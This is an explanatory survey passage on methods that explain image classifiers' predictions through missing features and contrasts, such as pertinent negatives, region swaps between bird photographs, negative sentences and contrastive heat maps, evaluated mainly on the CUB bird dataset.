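A direct test would add a small peak at a forbidden angle to a clean simulated pattern. If the predicted group changed to one that allows the peak, and an equally small peak at a permitted angle had no such effect, the network would be using the absence of a peak at the forbidden angle. Checking whether the attention at that angle had also changed would make sense only after this result.

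## Can an explanation name the feature that is missing?

Naming a missing feature requires a list of features that could have been present. A crystallographer can get this list from theory, which gives the peaks that other symmetries would allow. For a photograph of a bird, the list has to come from another species, so research on missing features usually starts with a contrastive question, such as why a network called this bird a crow and not a red-winged blackbird.

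Suppose the crow score is a fixed default, like the negative score in the watermark example. Then nothing in the picture answers the question "Why a crow?" The question "Why a crow and not a blackbird?" is about the gap between the crow and blackbird scores. If that gap is, say, $5 - 10r$, where $r$ is 1 if the photograph shows a red shoulder patch and 0 if it doesn't, then the whole answer is that the patch is missing.

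*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) formally defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features that can change the prediction while all other features keep their values. Here the set contains only $r$. The definition does not specify whether $r$ has to appear or disappear, so a useful method must also report the direction of the change. It also matters whether the method gets its answer from the network or from what people know about crows and blackbirds.

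### Pertinent negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for finding pertinent negatives, which are features whose absence supports a neural network's classification. Doctors use the same term for missing symptoms that support a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, for instance, probably has flu and not pneumonia. On handwritten digits, the method looks for the smallest addition to the black background that would change the classification. In one example, a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 would turn it into a 5, so the network classifies the digit as a 3 partly because that line is missing.

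The search adjusts an added image $\delta$, which may only brighten the background of the digit $x$. It minimises

$$\lambda f(\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \rho\,\|x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2,$$

$$f(\delta) = \max\Big(S_t(x+\delta) - \max_{i\neq t} S_i(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $t$ is the original answer. The value of $f$ falls as another class catches up with $t$, and stops falling once that class leads by $\kappa$. The two middle terms keep the addition small. AE is an autoencoder, a network that has learned to reproduce ordinary digits, so the last term penalises additions that make the digit look unusual.

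The result depends on the network, whose answer has to change, but the autoencoder makes it depend on how people write as well. The line that turns a 4 into a 9 became much bolder with the autoencoder, although a fainter line had already changed the network's answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues report that adding the pertinent negatives changed the class every time, as expected, because the search keeps only additions that do this. They also asked experts about 45 company invoices that a network had graded for fraud risk. The experts accepted 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives, which is evidence that these explanations are plausible.

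A pertinent negative also doesn't show which score changed. Suppose the model gives a digit a score of 8 for class "3" and 6 for class "5". Adding the line could change the answer either by raising the "5" score to 9 or by lowering the "3" score to 5. The "3" score encodes the line's absence, in the sense of Hesse and colleagues, only if adding the line lowers it. Reporting both scores before and after the addition would show which one changed.

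The larger difficulty is that the method treats black as the absence of signal. This works for white digits on a black page, but in a bird photograph the black pixels may be the bird. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested using the most common colour in a photograph instead, and counting any move away from it as an addition. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) objects that a background can have any colour, and that moving pixels away from one value can make the image unrealistic. Brightening the dark pixels of a crow against a white sky would make the crow vanish, but the original definition would count this as adding something.

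The same paper therefore defines addition in terms of concepts. Its method, CEM-MAF, has a function for each attribute that gives higher values when the attribute is more visible. The method can add concepts but not remove them. According to *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020), the values usually run from 0 to 1, and the altered image need not lie on the boundary between two classes, so the change may be larger than necessary.

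This is closer to what a birdwatcher means by a missing patch. However, a red patch replaces black feathers, so if "all-black wing" is one of the concepts, no image can gain the patch without losing that concept. The concept names are also only as reliable as the functions that score the concepts, and on CUB those scores often failed to respond to the part they were named for.

### Swapping parts of two birds

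*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes the new content from a second photograph, so it doesn't have to define absence. Suppose the network classifies one photograph as a crow and another as a blackbird. The method searches for the fewest regions that must be copied from the blackbird photograph into the crow photograph to change the crow photograph's classification to "blackbird".

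The copying takes place inside the network, at its last convolutional layer. For the VGG-16 that Goyal and colleagues trained on CUB, this layer is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with 512 numbers. If $f(I)$ is the crow's grid and $f(I')$ the blackbird's, the edited grid is

$$f(I^*) = (1-a)\odot f(I) + a\odot P f(I').$$

The list $a$ has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for the rest, and $P$ rearranges the blackbird's cells so that any of them can go in any position. Finding the smallest set of swaps would take too long, so the program chooses one swap at a time. It tries all $49 \times 49 = 2{,}401$ pairs of cells, keeps the swap that gives "blackbird" the highest log-probability, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

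This took an average of 7.4 swaps on CUB when the second species was chosen at random and 5.3 when it had similar attributes. The chosen cells lay on the bird 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the second photograph with another of the same species, the best cell in the first photograph agreed 78 per cent of the time. With a different second species, agreement fell to 42 per cent, as expected if the explanation depends on the contrast between the two species.

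In one of the paper's examples of a missing cue, the network misclassified a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird, probably because the red on its wing was hardly visible. The method compared the photo with one of another red-winged blackbird and copied the red spot from that second photo into the first.

Goyal and colleagues consider their explanations faithful by design because they come from the network itself. The network does respond to the swap, but the edited grid may be one that no photograph would produce, and each cell also contains information from outside its own square of the picture. The composite photographs in the paper only illustrate the swap, so they don't show that the network would respond the same way to a real bird with the new part.

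Some swaps also make little sense to a person. In one, the long legs of the second bird replaced the first bird's head. The two cells lay on the same labelled body part only 20 per cent of the time. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore added a second network, trained without labels, whose vectors $u_i$ and $u'_j$ are similar when two cells show the same kind of part. The probability that cell $i$ matches cell $j$ is

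$$m_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u'_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u_i\cdot u'_k/\tau)},$$

where $\tau = 0.1$ makes the choice sharper. The program now picks the swap with the highest value of $\log P(\text{blackbird}) + 0.4\log m_{ij}$. It can also choose cells from several blackbird photographs, in case the useful part is hidden in one of them. To save time, it first discards the 90 per cent of pairs that match worst.

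| Version, tested on CUB | Cells near a labelled part | Same part in both birds | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| With part matching | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| With several photographs | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| With both | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 |
| With both and the time-saving step | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 |

The first row's 8.3 per cent is lower than the 20 per cent in the original paper, perhaps because the two groups chose their pairs of species and photographs differently. Part matching alone increased the number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8, because the program chose swaps that a person would find sensible over swaps that affected the network more. The extra photographs more than offset this increase, but even the final version swapped matching parts in only about a third of cases.

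### Do the swaps teach people anything?

Goyal and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people learn to tell two species apart. Twenty-six graduate students in machine learning took part in sessions with 9 training and 5 test photographs each. After a wrong answer in training, they saw either the two highlighted regions, a Grad-CAM map, or only a message that they were wrong. Average test accuracy was 78.77 per cent with the highlighted regions, 74.29 per cent with Grad-CAM and 71.09 per cent with only the message.

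These differences could easily be due to chance. The advantage over the message was significant only at the 87 per cent level, and the advantage over Grad-CAM only at the 51 per cent level. Researchers usually require 95 per cent. Nine people without knowledge of machine learning improved from 61.7 to 72.4 per cent, but that group is very small.

Vandenhende and colleagues ran a larger study with 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species. In the learning phase, they blurred everything outside the selected regions. Workers who learned from the new method's regions classified 80.5 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for the method of Goyal and colleagues and 77.4 per cent for SCOUT, which finds its regions with attribution maps. On image pairs that the researchers selected because their method matched parts better there, the scores were 82.1 per cent for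 the new method, 64.3 per cent for Goyal and colleagues' method and 62.8 per cent for SCOUT. This second result is evidence that matching parts helps, but it overstates the usual advantage.

Both studies measure whether a region helps people recognise a bird. A region can do that even if the network relies mainly on something else, so good teaching results are not evidence of faithfulness.

### Which half of the swap mattered?

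Replacing a black shoulder with a red one both adds red and removes plain black. A region swap therefore can't show whether the network relies on a feature's presence or its absence, as Hesse and colleagues pointed out in 2026. For the misclassified blackbird, the red spot might raise the blackbird score or lower the cowbird score, and the swap looks the same in both cases.

Reading the two scores separately would answer that question, but not whether the new red or the lost black caused the change. Consider two networks and the gap between their blackbird and cowbird scores:

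| Shoulder | Network that counts red in favour of "blackbird" | Network that counts plain black against "blackbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Black, as in the original | −2 | −2 |
| Red, from another blackbird | +2 | +2 |
| Brown, from a third bird | −2 | +2 |

Swapping in a brown shoulder distinguishes the two networks because it removes the plain black without adding any red, whereas swapping in a red shoulder changes both networks' answers.

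Vandenhende and colleagues also named the attribute of each swapped part that they estimated contributed most to the change. The two species' labels differed on that attribute in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 67.0 per cent for the older swaps and 46.7 per cent for SCOUT. But an attribute can count as correct whether the bird has it or lacks it, and the correct answers come from CUB's species-level labels, not from the network.

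### Sentences about what the bird lacks

*Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives the most explicit answers. A typical explanation is "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), by the same four authors, describes a related system.

To explain why a photographed cardinal isn't a scarlet tanager, the system generates sentences that describe scarlet tanagers. It extracts phrases such as "black wings" from them and scores how well each phrase fits the photograph. It then uses fixed grammatical rules to turn the lowest-scoring phrase into a negative sentence.

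The better of two scoring models, the phrase-critic, starts with a separate program that finds the image region most likely to match each phrase. The critic combines the phrase, the region and the program's own score into one number. CUB has no labelled list of what each bird lacks, so the researchers made false descriptions by changing words in true ones, for example "red head" to "black head". Training minimises

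$$\max(0,\; s_{\text{false}} - s_{\text{true}} + 1),$$

which pushes the score of a true description at least one point above that of a false one. The method assumes that most attributes exclude one another. This is reasonable for eye colour but not for the wing of a red-winged blackbird, which is both red and black.

| How the system chose the missing phrase | Phrase appears in people's descriptions of the photograph | Accuracy of a text classifier after adding the phrase |
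|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.26% | 39.54% |
| Image-and-phrase classifier | 8.99% | 38.16% |
| Phrase-critic | 7.37% | 36.62% |

Lower is better in both columns. The first column probably understates the errors, because people don't describe everything they see. If nobody mentioned a bird's black beak, wrongly saying the bird lacked one would not count as a mistake. For the second column, the researchers added the supposedly missing attribute to a description of the bird and had a classifier predict the species from the text. The classifier's accuracy without the addition was 54.38 per cent. Random phrases caused most of the drop in accuracy, since they too came from descriptions of another species.

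*Grounding Visual Explanations* illustrates its negative sentences only with examples. When people checked its positive explanations, they judged every phrase correct in about 60 per cent of the sentences that the phrase-critic selected, so the critic still made many errors about what was in the picture. In one case, it attributed a red beak to a black-beaked bird because the bird was holding a red fruit.

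These sentences distinguish absence from presence, but they are not evidence of what the classifier used. Hendricks and colleagues state that their text is "not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network". The network might tell cardinals from tanagers by the crest alone, and the sentence would be the same. To test whether the sentence is true of the network, someone would have to paint the cardinal's wings black and see whether the gap between the cardinal and tanager scores shrinks.

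For one pair of species, the verbal explanation and the image swap both concern the beak. Hendricks and colleagues explain that a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill, and Goyal and colleagues change their network's confidence by replacing an auklet's beak with a cormorant's. The swap supports the idea that a network can use the beak, but it was tested on a different network from the one Hendricks and colleagues used, and it doesn't show that the beak's length mattered.

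### Heat maps of a difference

A heat map can also address a contrast. CALM's comparison of species pairs subtracted one finished map from another. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, instead change the score that Grad-CAM explains. For species $c$ and a similar species $d$, the weight of feature map $k$ becomes

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d,$$

with $\gamma = 0.6$ by default. The method averages the weighted maps over the three most similar species and then sets negative values to zero. It needs no photograph of those species.

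If a blue body supports both species equally, with a weight of 1 for each, its new weight is 0.4, so it appears fainter on the map. A feature that only counts against $d$, with a weight of 0 for $c$ and −1 for $d$, gets 0.6. A bright spot can therefore mean evidence for $c$ or evidence against $d$, and the map doesn't show which.

To test the maps, Zhang and colleagues masked the brightest 5 per cent of pixels and measured how much more the probability of the correct species fell than the probability of the closest competing species. They also measured what share of each map lay inside the box around the bird. Layer-CAM and Score-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM.

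| Original method, on CUB | Relative drop, original → Finer-CAM | Share inside the box, original → Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.582 → 0.629 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.106 → 0.110 | 0.625 → 0.682 |
| Score-CAM | 0.090 → 0.098 | 0.670 → 0.683 |

The improvements are consistent but small. The relative drop is also biased towards maps that explain the same gap it measures. On another bird dataset, comparing the right species with the network's second choice raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.198, while comparing it with the fourth choice gave no increase.

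Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM*, replace the other species' score with a group of its photographs. They average each feature map over the image to get a list of numbers $z$, and compute the mean $\hat\mu$ of these lists for the reference group. The map is

$$M = \sum_k w_k A^k, \qquad w = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu),$$

where $S_v$ measures how much the reference photographs vary among themselves. A feature gets a large weight if this photograph differs from the group and the group's members are alike. To answer "why not a crow?", the user chooses crows as the reference group.

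The formula uses neither the class scores nor the prediction. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it lets them explain networks that have no classes. But suppose a cormorant's photograph shows water, the crows' photographs don't, and the classifier gives the water feature a weight of zero. DiffCAM can still mark the water, because it shows how the network's internal features differ between the photographs, whether or not the classifier uses that difference.

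On CUB, Li and colleagues compared the marked regions with the parts whose labels differ between the two species. Precision is the share of the marked region that falls on those parts, and recall is the share of those parts that the method marked.

| Method | Random species: precision | Random species: recall | Similar species: precision | Similar species: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
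| CounteRGAN | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| GALORE | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| DiffCAM | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

CounteRGAN generates altered images, and GALORE combines attribution maps. DiffCAM matched or beat the others, but its recall was low and it led only slightly on similar species. These scores again measure agreement with what people recorded about the birds.

Neither kind of heat map can show which feature is missing from the photograph. For example, suppose a feature map $A^k$ responds only to red shoulder patches, and DiffCAM compares a photograph of a crow with blackbirds, whose average for this feature is 2. The crow has no red patch, so $z_k - \hat\mu_k = -2$, and if the features vary independently, the weight is negative. The negative weight reflects the missing patch, but DiffCAM multiplies it by $A^k$, which is zero everywhere in this photograph, so the information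 is lost. The same multiplication removes it from Finer-CAM.

Li and colleagues' full answer to "why not?" is two maps, one for each species. On a blackbird compared with crows, the red patch is active and the map can mark it. A user can then check the crow and see that it has no such patch. Like non-target attribution, this shows the missing feature on an image that has it.

### Generating the missing part

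*Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) distinguishes region swaps from methods that create the altered image with a generative model. A generative method could give a crow a red shoulder without using a second photograph or leaving a visible seam.

*FiRe* (2026) describes how the diffusion methods developed. The first, DiME, uses the classifier's gradient for the desired class to guide each step from noise to image. It is slow because the classifier needs a clean image, and the method must repeatedly finish removing the noise to produce one. ACE starts with a small change that fools the classifier, then uses a diffusion model to make that change more meaningful to people. Later methods add text prompts or other guidance, so the resulting change no longer depends on the classifier alone. *CLEAR* (2026) aims to preserve image regions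 accurately, which matters for an absence test because a new background could also change the score.

Even a realistic image doesn't show which part of the edit mattered. If the generator reddens the shoulder and also lengthens the beak, either change may have altered the prediction.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the classifier into the generator through a layer of named concepts that guide the change. In principle, a user could raise "red wing" and "brown wing" separately and make the comparison that a single swap leaves out. However, the explanation would apply to that built-in classifier, not to a finished network that someone wants to audit. It would also work only if each concept could change without altering the others.
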